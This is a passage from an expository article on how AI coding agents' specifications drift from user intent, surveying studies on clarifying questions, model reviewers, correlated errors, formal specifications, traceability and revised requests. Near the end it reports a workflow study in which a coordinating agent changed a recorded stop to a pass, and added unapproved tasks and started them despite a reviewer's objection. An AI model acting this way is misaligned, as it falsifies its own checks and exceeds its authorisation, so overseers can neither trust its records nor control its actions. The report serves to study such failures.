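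Fang and colleagues tested CONTRA on 419 underspecified tasks and 80 complete ones, with up to five questions per task. The table averages the results for four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. "Useful questions" is the share of questions that matched one on the benchmark's list of necessary questions and had not already come up. "Gaps found" is the share of that list the method covered. In Ask-or-Assume, a second agent reviews the decision to ask or proceed.

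| Method | Useful questions | Gaps found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telling the model it may ask | 41.6% | 19.3% |
| Ask-or-Assume | 33.0% | 23.6% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% |

CONTRA did best on both measures but still missed most of the gaps. Its behaviour test also removes some good questions. Switching that test off for GPT-5-mini raised the share of gaps found from 34.6% to 38.9% but lowered the share of useful questions from 36.2% to 28.0%.

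Better questions made little difference to the finished programs. With GPT-5.5, 64.6% of programs for underspecified tasks passed the tests after CONTRA's questions, compared with 64.0% for ClarifyGPT and 62.5% when the model was simply allowed to ask. The gains were similarly small with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The published results don't show whether the model often guessed the missing details correctly or failed to use the answers.

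### Models as reviewers of requirements

A simpler check is to ask a model what is wrong with the specification. This needs no programs or test inputs, so it also works for requirements that are hard to test by running code.

Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026), in *Two Truths and A Lie?*, tested ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic as reviewers of requirements. The main test used 13 requirements for a robotic mechanism on the International Space Station. Three of the researchers first agreed on which requirements had which faults, using criteria from a systems engineering handbook, such as whether a requirement is complete and unambiguous. Each model then reviewed the set 100 times, with a project description for reference.

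In a typical run, Claude Opus 4.7 found 33% of the faults and raised false alarms in 11% of the places without one. GPT-5 found 47% but raised false alarms in 24%. The set contained about 30 faults among 117 possible ones, so Opus 4.7 would find about 10 and report roughly 10 more that the experts didn't recognise. It found 13% of the faults in its worst run and 50% in its best. Newer models weren't reliably better, and GPT-5.5 found only 30%.

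Opus 4.7 rarely found the faults that matter most for intent drift. A distorted requirement fails the correctness criterion because it doesn't accurately represent the need it came from, and an unwanted addition fails the necessity criterion because no need calls for it. Opus 4.7 typically missed 89% of the correctness faults and never found a necessity fault in 100 runs. It did better with ambiguous wording, finding about half the faults, but it also objected to about a third of the requirements that the experts considered clear.

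This is a small test with a basic prompt, and better instructions or newer models might improve the results. The models also did better on a second set of 20 requirements, which engineering students had written in 20 minutes and which had more obvious faults. GPT-5 found 61% of those faults, with false alarms in only 3% of the other places. A specification written by a model is usually tidy, so the first, harder set is probably the better guide to how well a reviewer would perform on it.

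### Why a second model may make the same mistake

A model that reviews its own specification is likely to read the instruction the same way again. Using another company's model may not prevent this, because the two models may share defaults, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's did in the to-do list experiment.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors among models that judge which of two responses is better. GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one set of comparisons, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The researchers express the loss of independent evidence as

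effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For these three, that is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same one.

The same correlation would matter a great deal for a writer and a reviewer. Suppose each misreads 8% of instructions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.08², or 0.64%, of cases. With a correlation of 0.56, the figure is

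0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 0.048

or 4.8%. The reviewer would then miss more than half of the writer's misreadings, even though it is right 92% of the time. Hossain and colleagues studied judgements about responses and not readings of requirements, so this is only an illustration.

Other work has found similar patterns. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors correlate more strongly among accurate models and among models that share a developer or underlying architecture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of automatic judge tended to be wrong in the same places. It lists shared training and overly literal reading among the possible causes, but its data can't distinguish between them.

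Adding weaker models makes the group more independent without necessarily making it more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the effective number of judges was 3.8. The majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

A reviewer with the same defaults can still help if it lists decisions instead of judging them. Fang and colleagues built a plugin for Claude Code in which a separate reviewer reads the request and the changed code, but not the agent's own account of its work. On 40 small tasks, the plugin listed 262 decisions, 116 of which came only from this reviewer. The agent and the reviewer both ran on Claude Opus 5, so the extra decisions came from a second look, not a different model. The researchers didn't measure how many of the 262 decisions a developer would have wanted to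 change.

For the shop, such a list might include the decision to resend a payment after a timeout. A reviewer that has seen only the owner's request and the code has no reason to call that decision wrong, because the owner asked for it.

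## Turning the specification into something a person can check

Listing the decisions in a specification helps only if somebody can tell which of them are wrong, and a computer can't do that alone. Suppose two shop owners type the same instruction, have the same project files, and get the same specification, which says to resend timed-out payments. One owner knows that this will charge some customers twice and accepts it, while the other doesn't know and wouldn't accept it. A program that compares the specification with the instruction and the files receives the same input in both cases, so it gives the same result, which is wrong for one of the owners.

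In verification, the computer has both the code and the specification to check it against, but in validation it has the specification without the user's intent. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, therefore holds that no algorithm can ensure that a specification matches that intent. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) likewise rules out any formal guarantee while the intent exists only in the user's mind and in imperfect prose. Evidence of intent has to come from the user or from records of what they want, such as a refund policy. Software can make this evidence easier to collect by turning pages of requirements into small questions that the user can answer reliably.

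### From single examples to full specifications

Lahiri uses the term intent formalization for automatically translating informal intent into specifications that a computer can check. Spec Kit's documents don't qualify because they are ordinary prose, which no program can run against the code. Checkable specifications range from single examples to complete descriptions, as the table shows for the shop's retry module.

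| Form | Example | How a computer uses it | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test | Order 1 was paid but the response was lost. After the module runs, there is one charge. | Runs the module on this order | This order |
| Contract checked while the program runs | After the module runs, no order has more than one charge. | Checks the condition on every run | Every order that actually comes in |
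| Full formal specification | The complete rules for charging, for all orders and all failures | Tries to prove that the code always follows the rules | Every case that the rules describe |
| Domain-specific language | The whole payment process in a specialised notation | Generates the code from it | Everything the notation can express |

A contract usually has two parts. The precondition P states what must hold before a function runs, and the postcondition Q states what must hold afterwards. To prove that a function C meets its contract is to prove that

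for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(x, C(x)) holds

Wider coverage takes more effort. The owner can judge the test in a few seconds, but it covers only one order. A proof can cover every order, but somebody has to write the rules, including how the payment company's system behaves when a connection fails, in a formal notation that the owner probably can't read. Lahiri suggests starting with a few tests at the points where models are most likely to misread the instruction, and going further where reliability matters more.

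Early evidence supports the more demanding forms too. According to Lahiri, postconditions that models wrote from plain-language descriptions caught one in eight of the real bugs in a collection from large Java projects. A system called 3DGen translated the prose standards for 20 network formats into a domain-specific language, from which a compiler generated provably correct code for reading those formats. But network standards are long, careful documents, so the 3DGen result is weak evidence of what a model can do with a single sentence.

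### One example that separates two readings

The instruction "Find the shared elements from two lists" could mean listing each shared element once, or keeping repeats, so that a number occurring twice in both lists occurs twice in the result.

For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], both readings give [2, 3], so a user who approves that result hasn't chosen between them. For [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], the first reading gives [2] and the second gives [2, 2]. A user who rejects [2, 2] has chosen the first reading without reading any code.

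Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe a tool called TiCoder that looks for examples like the second one. A model writes many candidate programs and tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every program. Like ClarifyGPT, it relies on differences in behaviour. If a programs pass a test and b programs fail it, the test's score is

s = min(a, b) / max(a, b)

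With ten programs, an even split scores 1 and a 9–1 split scores about 0.11. TiCoder shows the user the test with the highest score, because an even split lets it discard half the programs whichever way the user answers. If all the programs behave alike, every test scores 0. Semantic collapse therefore affects this method too, because TiCoder can't use the scores to pick out a test that would expose the shared misreading.

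### Scoring a specification

A few examples are easy to judge, but a specification that covers all inputs needs checking itself. Researchers can do this on problems that already have a correct program, known as the reference. In Lahiri's terms, a specification is sound if it accepts correct behaviour and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. To measure completeness, researchers alter the reference program to produce wrong versions, called mutants, and count how many the specification rejects:

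completeness = mutants rejected / all mutants

Some papers use the two words the other way round.

Suppose the reference program lists each shared element once. For the lists [1, 2, 2, 3] and [2, 2, 3, 4], it returns [2, 3]. Four mutants return [], [2], [2, 2, 3], and [1, 2, 3, 4].

| Specification | Accepts the correct result? | Mutants rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No condition at all | Yes | 0 of 4 |
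| Every element of the result is in both lists, with no repeats | Yes | 2 of 4 |
| An element is in the result exactly when it is in both lists, with no repeats | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| The result keeps repeats that occur in both lists | No | 3 of 4 |

The empty condition never rejects anything, so it is sound but its completeness is zero. Since every program meets it, a proof that one does is worthless. The specification in the last row comes from the wrong reading but still rejects most of the mutants, so a high completeness score means little unless the specification is also sound.

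GPT-4 wrote the second specification in the table for this task, and the researchers who reviewed it had labelled it strong. In the 2024 paper, Lahiri scored it using only tests, without a reference program. A verifier checked that the specification accepted each expected output, then checked how many altered outputs it rejected. One test expected 4, 5, but the specification also accepted 4 alone, and its completeness score was 0.6. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" in the formal condition fixes the specification.

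Lahiri's tool could score 64 of the 153 specifications in that collection, and its results mostly agreed with the human labels. It found at least two more specifications that reviewers had wrongly labelled strong. One was for a program that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but the specification required only that the result be at least that large. For the list 1, 4, 9, it would therefore accept a million as well as the correct answer, 8.

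The tests also confirmed that GPT-4 had misread the instruction to remove duplicates. Its specification kept one copy of each number, but the tests required removing every number that appeared more than once. The check caught this because the tests already recorded the right reading. It can be done before anyone writes code, but it depends on correct tests. Whoever copied the tests in this collection had made a few mistakes, such as giving 25 as the cube of 5.

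A low score doesn't always mean that a model misread the task. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, had six models write specifications for 164 short programming problems. A specification passed if a prover, itself a language model, could show that it accepted all the correct outputs and couldn't show that it accepted any wrong ones. The best model's specifications passed on 28.1% of the problems. But the same prover could show that specifications written by experts accepted all the correct outputs on only 30.5% of the problems. This suggests that the prover's limits account for much of the best model's low score. Many of the other models' specifications failed earlier, because they weren't valid in the formal language.

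### When there is no reference and no user

For a new idea, there is no reference program, and the user may not have supplied any tests. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to validate specifications without either in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*. Their method generates several formal specifications of a task and cuts them into pieces in two different ways, which gives two small formal languages with different building blocks. The model then writes the specification separately in each language, and the method accepts the result only if a solver proves that the two versions mean the same thing. The idea is that a model is less likely to make the same mistake twice if it has to express its reading in different ways.

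This helped, but some of the accepted specifications were still wrong. In six combinations of model and benchmark, between 50% and 81% of the accepted specifications were correct as far as the tests could show, compared with 28% to 70% for a simple majority vote. The method was also much more cautious, accepting a specification for about 30% of the tasks on the easier benchmark and 9% on the harder one, compared with 73% and 49% for the vote. Mistakes remained correlated. When both versions of a specification on the easier benchmark were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 21.9% of the time, down from 25.2% when the model used an ordinary formal language for both.

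Specifications can agree with one another without settling what the user meant. In one task, the program has to check whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, occurs inside another word. The instruction doesn't cover the case in which the second word is empty. Eight of ten specifications in one language required the answer "no" in that case, while all ten in the other language required "yes". The answer would have looked settled to someone who saw the specifications in only one language. Dai and colleagues conclude that only the user can decide which reading is right, but the comparison at least produces a precise question to ask.

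### Confirming tests instead of reading code

Fakhoury and colleagues tested whether such questions help people. They recruited 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from academia, and gave each three short tasks. Each task came with five programs, and the participant had to find the correct one or say that none was correct. Four were buggy programs written by a model, and the fifth was the correct solution from a benchmark.

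Every participant used a different assistant for each task. The first showed all five programs. The second began with two tests and asked whether each should pass or fail. The third showed the inputs of those tests and asked for the right output. The second and third assistants then removed any programs that conflicted with the answers.

| | Programs only | Approve or reject tests | Supply the output |
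| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks answered correctly | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |

The gain in correct answers was statistically significant only for approving or rejecting tests. The differences in time weren't significant, so the extra questions didn't noticeably slow people down. Both kinds of question significantly reduced the load people reported.

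Part of the gain came from having fewer programs to compare. Participants who judged the tests correctly had three or four programs left instead of five, which raises the chance of guessing the right one from 20% to between 25% and 33%. That increase is too small to explain a rise from 40% to 84%. Participants could also use the tests as a starting point for their own checks, and people seem to think in examples. One participant who had no tests was unsure what an "increasing contiguous subsequence" was, and made up the list 1, 2, 4, 1 to ask about it.

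The study was small, and its tasks were short functions. The researchers explained each task and answered questions about it, so the participants knew what the program should do. The results therefore show that tests help people recognise a correct program when they already know what it should do, which is easier than working out what they want.

A wrong answer has a lasting effect in this method because it removes the correct program from the list. In one task, the program had to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that was missing from a sorted list. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with the answer 0 approved it. When participants had to supply the answer themselves, half wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved a test that gave 3.

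In another task, both tests gave the wrong answer, and every participant who had to approve or reject them rejected both. One test had an error that was easy to see, because it accepted the text "Hello_world" for a function that should allow only lowercase letters. A plausible wrong answer may be much harder to reject, as it is when people approve a finished text they haven't examined closely. Asking people to write the output themselves prevents them from approving out of habit, but it also gives them more chances to make a mistake.

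On larger sets of problems, Fakhoury and colleagues used a simulated user that answered according to the reference program. With GPT-4-32k, the share of correct programs on 427 short Python exercises rose from 67.1% to 81.6% after a single yes-or-no answer. Four more answers raised it only to 83.7%. Putting all the exercises' own tests into the prompt instead gave 80.9%. One well-chosen question did about as well partly because TiCoder discards programs that fail an approved test, whereas a model that has seen the tests can still write a program that fails them. The researchers treat the simulated-user figures as an upper limit, since the simulated user never makes a mistake.

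The model also has to come up with a suitable test. In the first TiCoder paper, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), the first test shown to the simulated user matched the user's intent in 61% of problems on one benchmark and 73% on another. After ten tests, the figures were 87% and 96%.

### Reading the rules themselves

Fuller specifications are harder for people to check. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people formal rules for robots playing capture the flag. Some participants were members of the public and others were formal methods researchers. Each judged 30 sets of rules, deciding whether every plan that followed the rules would win, whether a plan could follow them and still lose, or whether no plan could follow them.

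Participants were right 45% of the time, while random guessing among three answers would give 33%. Translating the symbols into English made no measurable difference, although participants preferred the English version. They also leaned towards approval, and more often than not they were right about good rules but wrong about rules that allowed the robots to lose. People who knew formal methods well scored somewhat better, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

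Most participants had just learned the game and the notation, and their mistakes had few consequences, so an engineer checking a familiar system may do better. Still, the tendency to approve is a problem for validation, which is meant to find the bad rules. The inspection experiments by Kamsties and colleagues showed that reviewing ordinary prose is hard too.

Siu and colleagues suggest showing people several specifications and asking which one is right, so that nobody can simply say yes. They also suggest showing example runs next to the rules. Both ideas resemble TiCoder's questions, but Siu and colleagues didn't test either in their study.

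Ratings from trained readers don't show whether those readers would notice a mistake. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 students who had learned a formal notation rated specifications for 14 functions. They scored the system's model-written specifications about the same as the reference ones. That may mean the specifications were good, but nobody planted errors to see whether the students would catch them.

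### Prototypes

A prototype lets people react to something that looks like the product. The simplest kind is a screen mockup, a sketch of what the user will see at each step. *Assessing the Effect of Screen Mockups on the Comprehension of Functional Requirements* (Scanniello, Ricca and colleagues, 2014) reports four experiments in which 139 people answered questions about requirements documents for two desktop programs. The documents described each task a user could perform, with or without screen mockups.

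People understood the requirements much better with the mockups and didn't need significantly more effort. Their efficiency, which is how much they understood relative to the effort they spent, almost doubled. Participants benefited regardless of their background. An earlier replication with undergraduates by Ricca, Scanniello and colleagues (2010) also found that mockups help.

Mockups also seem to take little effort to make. *On the Effort of Augmenting Use Cases with Screen Mockups* (Scanniello, 2010) reports a preliminary study in which participants considered drawing them little work compared with writing the use case descriptions. Language models may reduce the effort further. *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) describes an assistant that helps people build interface prototypes from short written requirements.

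But the mockup experiments measured how well people understood the requirements they were given, not whether they noticed that a requirement was wrong. People need to understand a requirement to notice that it is wrong, but they can understand it and still miss the error. A mockup also shows only what happens on the screen. The shop owner could approve a drawing of the checkout page with a "Trying again" message without learning about the second charge. A working prototype would be more useful if it simulated a lost response and then showed two payments on the customer's bank statement.

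### Cases that nobody thought of

The owner will see that statement only if somebody thinks of simulating a lost response. Tests have the same limit, because an owner who makes the same mistake about timeouts as the model won't ask for the test the model left out.

Records can supply cases that neither of them would imagine. In the shop, a tool could sort past orders by whether the checkout reported success and whether the payment company recorded a payment. The owner could then look at one order from each of the four combinations. One is the order that timed out although the customer had paid. The owner can say that this customer shouldn't pay again without knowing anything about timeouts. Somebody still has to choose the right things to sort by, though, and a new shop has no past orders.

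A contract or a proof covers more cases than any list of examples, but it covers only the properties that its conditions state. The contract in the table, which allows at most one charge per order, would prevent the double payment. But a module that never charged anyone would also satisfy it, so the owner would need a second condition to make sure that the shop gets paid.

### Correct proofs of the wrong property

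A proof shows that the code meets the specification, so it doesn't catch mistakes in the specification itself. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) found such a mistake in a benchmark's reference specification for computing the area of a triangle from its base and height. The formula groups its conditions so that all of them apply only when the base is 0. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, the area is 3, but a program that returned 999 would also meet the specification and could pass verification. Checking a model's specification against this reference would also be misleading, because a correct specification would not match it.

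Preconditions can hide mistakes too. Nair and colleagues wrote a specification whose postcondition accepted every correct output in the tests and rejected every wrong one, but whose precondition ruled out all the inputs the program was supposed to handle. The specification therefore placed no requirements on what the program did with those inputs. The researchers wrote it to demonstrate the problem and didn't measure how often models make this mistake. To catch it, they separately check how many of the required inputs the precondition allows.

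The shop's contract could fail in a similar way. Suppose the precondition is that the first payment failed, and the postcondition is that the customer has paid once after a successful retry. Code that resends the payment meets this contract, and a verifier can prove that it does. A verifier would normally check that the precondition holds whenever the module runs, but that depends on what happened inside the payment company's system, which the verifier can't inspect. Someone therefore has to supply an assumption about which responses mean that the payment failed. An owner who believes that a timeout means a failed payment would approve an assumption that says so. The proof would then be correct, but customers whose first payment went through despite a timeout would pay twice.

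## Tracing each line to its source when the request changes

The shop owner is more likely to question an assumption about timeouts if the specification shows that the model supplied it. Trace links can show this. A trace link records where a line of a specification came from or which work implements it.

*An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (Gotel and Finkelstein, 1994) defines traceability as the ability to follow the life of a requirement forwards and backwards. Some links connect a requirement to the remark, document or record behind it, and others connect it to the design, code and tests. Someone who looks for the origin of each line in a finished specification will notice additions, because nothing the user said led to them. Checking that each of the user's remarks led to a line in the specification will reveal omissions, at least of things the user mentioned.

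### A specification with marked sources

Suppose the owner types "Add a retry module to pay again". The model asks how long the module should try, and the owner answers "Keep trying for a day". The model then reads the project's files and writes a seven-line specification. It marks each line as stated if the owner said it, inferred if it follows from a record the model can name, and assumed if the model chose it without evidence.

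| Line | Requirement | Mark | Source | Work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | After a timeout, the module gets the order paid without the customer starting again. | Stated | "Add a retry module to pay again" | Retry queue |
| 2 | The module keeps trying for 24 hours. | Stated | "Keep trying for a day" | Stop timer |
| 3 | Before each attempt, the module checks whether an earlier payment went through. If so, it sends nothing. | Inferred | Line 1, and the payment log for an order that timed out although the customer had paid | Payment lookup, test with a lost response |
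| 4 | The shop reserves the goods for 24 hours. | Inferred | Line 2, and the stock settings, which put unpaid goods back on sale after an hour | Stock hold |
| 5 | The shop keeps permission to charge the card until the attempts end. | Inferred | Line 2, and the payment company's manual, which says a checkout expires after 30 minutes | Stored card token |
| 6 | The module waits ten minutes between attempts. | Assumed, to carry out line 2 | None | Delay setting |
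| 7 | The customer gets an email if the last attempt fails. | Assumed, to carry out line 1 | None | Email template |

How a reviewer checks a line depends on its mark. For a stated line, the reviewer only needs to compare the requirement with the quoted words. For an inferred line, the reviewer opens the record and decides whether it supports the requirement. Only the owner can settle an assumed line, though the ten-minute delay may not be worth asking about. A line's consequences also matter. Line 5 deserves an early look because it lets the shop charge a card later.

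A mark shows where a line came from, but the line can still be wrong. If the model had misread "pay again" and written "submit the payment again", it would still have marked that line as stated, and a reviewer in a hurry might have skipped it. The quotation beside the line might let a careful reader notice the mistake, unless they misread it the same way. Marks also don't show which lines the model left out.

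The marks also come from the same model that wrote the lines. A program can check that the quoted words occur in the conversation and that the log contains the order, but it can't check that the requirement follows from them.

### Why links to the origin are usually missing

Gotel and Finkelstein spent a year studying traceability through focus groups, questionnaires and interviews with more than 100 practitioners. They also reviewed over 100 tools. Most of the problems that people blamed on poor traceability came from weak or missing links between requirements and their origins. The tools mainly traced requirements from the finished specification onwards, and did little to show how people had arrived at them.

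One reason is that the people who would have to record these links often don't need them. Gotel and Finkelstein found that the recorders saw the job as an optional extra that took a lot of work and brought them little benefit. Nobody had put some of the necessary knowledge into words, and the recorders' interest faded once the customer had signed off the specification. The people who later needed the links couldn't say in advance what they would want to know, so they asked whoever had been there.

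Links to the work are hard to maintain too. *ReqToCode* (2026) cites a study in which 55 practitioners still saw traceability as costly manual work that rapid development often undid. In most tools, a link is an entry in a separate system, so a developer can delete the function that implements a requirement without getting a warning. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) proposes that developers mention a requirement's number in the code as part of their normal work, so that a scanner can build the link. This keeps the links up to date, but someone still has to record why the requirement exists.

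A language model could make tracing much less work. It has the conversation and the files available when it writes a line, so it can note the source at the same time. The note is also more useful than it used to be, because the user may have expressed the wish only in the conversation. Agarwal and colleagues point out that intent stated only in a chat disappears with the session, so teammates can't review it and later agents can't read it.

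### Trace links and maintenance

The best-known experiment on the benefits of trace links is Mäder and Egyed's *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (2015). In it, 71 people redid real maintenance tasks on two projects that other developers had written, with trace links for half of the tasks. They sketched their solutions on paper, which reduced the influence of programming skill. With links, they were 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions.

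The experiment shows that links from requirements to code help people work out what to change in an unfamiliar program. It didn't test whether links help anyone detect intent drift. If a requirement misstated what the customer wanted, a link could lead a developer to the wrong change just as quickly.

### Specifications in everyday use

Agarwal and colleagues studied how people use spec-driven development. They analysed 99 Reddit posts and comments, interviewed 21 practitioners (eight of whom had built tools for it), and examined 266 active repositories from SpecMine, their collection of 470,795 specification files.

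Agents wrote most of the drafts, and people supplied the intent and reviewed the result. This moved much of the effort from coding to planning and review. One team on Reddit reported that its spec-driven runs typically used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) as direct prompting and took about twice as long. Several interviewees found long specifications tiring to read. Most interviewees who used the tools but had not built one read only parts of the specifications or had other agents review them.

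The repositories also contain few signs of human review. Of the specification files with a recorded history, 98.3% had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on particular lines. Some teams may have discussed their specifications outside GitHub, in meetings or chats. Still, if most people read only part of a specification, marks could help by pointing them to the assumed lines.

Most participants said that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. After months of use, one team on Reddit concluded, "We couldn't prove it improved the code."

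Detailed specifications seem especially likely to go out of date. Most toolmakers advise keeping what the software should do separate from how to build it. But when Agarwal and colleagues had a model classify a sample of 1,000 documents, the results implied that 77.6% of specifications contained implementation detail. Three-quarters of those named things such as classes, functions, file paths or library versions. Developers often change these without changing what the program does, so a line that names them can become false while the intent behind it stays the same. This is a reasonable inference, but the researchers didn't measure how quickly specifications go out of date.

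In one of their examples, a specification says a login session expires after 30 minutes, but the code allows 60. Either the agent ignored the specification, or somebody later chose 60 and left the specification unchanged. Participants had built checks that could detect such a mismatch but couldn't show whether the specification or the code was wrong. A link from the code to a later request for 60 minutes would show that the specification is out of date. Without one, a coding mistake is more likely, though somebody may have made the change without recording it.

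Keeping old specifications doesn't guarantee a record of why they changed. OpenSpec, a popular tool, keeps one current specification for each part of a system and archives a separate record of every change. The sample contained 19,067 archived records and 6,644 current specifications. Most of the archived records were agents' descriptions of what had changed, without the reasons. An agent can also mistake an old record for a current one. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents followed an outdated instruction file instead of the existing code in 90.1% of choices when no further instruction corrected the file.

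### The audit trail of one workflow

Abdo and Brom's study covers nine pieces of work in seven projects, ranging from scientific software to books and the paper itself. They used their own workflow for Claude Code, in which a person approves the specification, the plan and the task list, each before the next stage begins. A coordinating agent then gives each task to another agent, along with a list of the files it may change. After each block of tasks, the coordinator compares the project's files with an earlier inventory.

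The workflow requires links to sources because an agent has to confirm every technical claim in a specification in a source it has opened. A separate reviewing agent checks this and other rules. Its surviving reports cover 20 documents, and in 15 of them the first review found at least one fault serious enough to block progress. The most common such fault was a technical claim without proof, which the reviewer cited 15 times. It also cited eight cases where a specification didn't cover an earlier decision and six where a specification made decisions of its own. A reviewer can look for all of these faults by following links. Nobody checked how many of the reported faults were real or how many the reviewer missed.

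The file checks flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 cases. Six came from a cloud-sync program, and only one came from an agent carrying out a task. In three cases, the coordinator had changed files outside any task because Abdo and Brom had requested or authorised it during the work. Every undeclared change was supposed to stop the work, but the check stopped it in only four cases. In another, the coordinator recorded a stop and seconds later ran a script to change it to a pass. The original entry survived only because the script edited the wrong row.

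A task can be linked to a user's words even when those words don't authorize it. In one incident, the coordinator asked whether to keep the original figures in a book chapter or replace them with openly licensed ones. The authors replied with a request to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The coordinator took this as consent to replace the figures and added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved them, but the coordinator edited the tasks and started them within two minutes. The authors later ordered it to undo the replacement. The tasks would have passed a check that only required them to have a source, but a person who saw the question next to the reply could have noticed that the reply didn't choose either option.

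Abdo and Brom were the only users of the workflow, made no comparison with work done without the controls, and had Claude Code analyse logs that it had written itself. Their study is therefore better evidence of how such records go wrong than of how much they help. It still suggests that the agent doing the work should not make the final decision on whether its links are valid.

### Why withdrawals are harder than additions

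Trace links are also useful when the owner has a change of mind. Zhang and colleagues describe the current request as a set of requirements G, which a user can edit in these ways:

- adding a requirement g gives G ∪ {g}
- withdrawing it gives G \ {g}
- replacing it with g′ gives (G \ {g}) ∪ {g′}

When requirements are written like this, withdrawing one is as simple as adding one. But a model usually works from a conversation, which still contains the old words after the user has taken them back. Adding a requirement leaves everything said earlier valid, but when the user withdraws one, the model has to work out which statement the user means, disregard it, and undo whatever it had concluded from it.

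Withdrawing an instruction can also reopen a question. If the owner says "Forget about trying for a day", the specification no longer defines when the module should stop.

### Benchmarks with users who revise their requests

Liu, Lin and colleagues tested 12 models on requests for information from databases, using 514 queries from the BIRD benchmark. After the model's first query, a simulated user changed a value, removed a filter or asked for different information. In at least 94.9% of cases, the model's new query dropped or replaced some part of the old one, which the researchers count as recognising the change. This is a lenient measure, because dropping the wrong part would also count. The new query returned the right result only about half the time.

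Removing a filter was the hardest change for 10 of the 12 models. GPT-5.4 gave the right result in 61.7% of cases when the user wanted different output, but in 42.3% when the user removed a filter. Removing a filter leaves the simplest query to write, so the models seem to struggle with working out what the user has withdrawn.

A model can also carry an earlier misreading into a revised query. In one example, a user asked for coaches who had "disappointing seasons" between 2000 and 2010, then asked for all years. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 both removed the dates correctly. But their original queries used the coach's own results to measure each season when the user meant the team's, and their revised queries repeated that mistake.

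Zhang and colleagues used a wider range of tasks, including programming, maths and summarising. Their simulated users replaced some details and withdrew others. The researchers kept a withdrawn requirement in the test only if obeying it would change the verdict on the result. The eight models fully completed 58–64% of 125 tasks when a single message contained the final request, but only 18–26% after the dialogues with the most revisions. Those dialogues were also longer, but a separate control for length suggests that length explains little of the loss. The test doesn't show how much of the loss came from withdrawals and how much from replacements. Agents often correctly left a withdrawn item out of the final answer, and one common mistake with replacements was putting the new value in the wrong place.

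In both of these benchmarks, the user announces each change. *Beyond Oracle Communication* presents Drift-Bench++, in which the user may change course without saying so, sometimes because the agent's question made them reconsider. Every question also uses up some of the user's limited patience, and a rejected proposal uses up more.

After such a change, asking questions helped more in some tasks than in others. In online shopping, an agent that never asked succeeded in 45.9% of cases, and the best method reached 53.3%. In retail customer service, where agents could alter orders, the figures were 33.3% and 61.9%. In the shopping tasks, the rate of failures that still matched the old request ranged from 4.4% to 9.7% across methods. Most failures therefore had other causes, such as never finding out some of what the user wanted.

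These benchmarks change the request on purpose, so they don't show how often users change their own requests. Changes of goal were uncommon in the SWE-chat sessions. *Beyond Oracle Communication* also examined 16,596 sessions from a working agent product and found the same types of changes as in its benchmark. Among the sessions on which two judges agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between what the user asked for and what they wanted, but that figure includes requests that were unclear from the start.

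### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Models can lose track of a request even when the user only adds to it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. For example, the user might first ask only how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, then say in later messages how many snowballs he makes in an hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

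Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task and found that they scored 39% lower on average when they received an instruction in parts than when they received it all at once. The models tended to assume the missing details, offer a finished answer too early and then rely on that answer even when new information contradicted it. The researchers consider 39% an underestimate of the loss in real use, because their simulated user always supplied enough information by the end.

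Those models are now old, and newer ones seem to cope better with some tasks. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, separately tested the effects of late details, changed details and a switch to a related task. Each type of change happened twice in a conversation. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-5.5 got right.

| How the request arrived | Maths | Database queries | Web search | Software |
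| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All in one message | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Some details came later | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Some details changed | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| The task changed | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All of these changes | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

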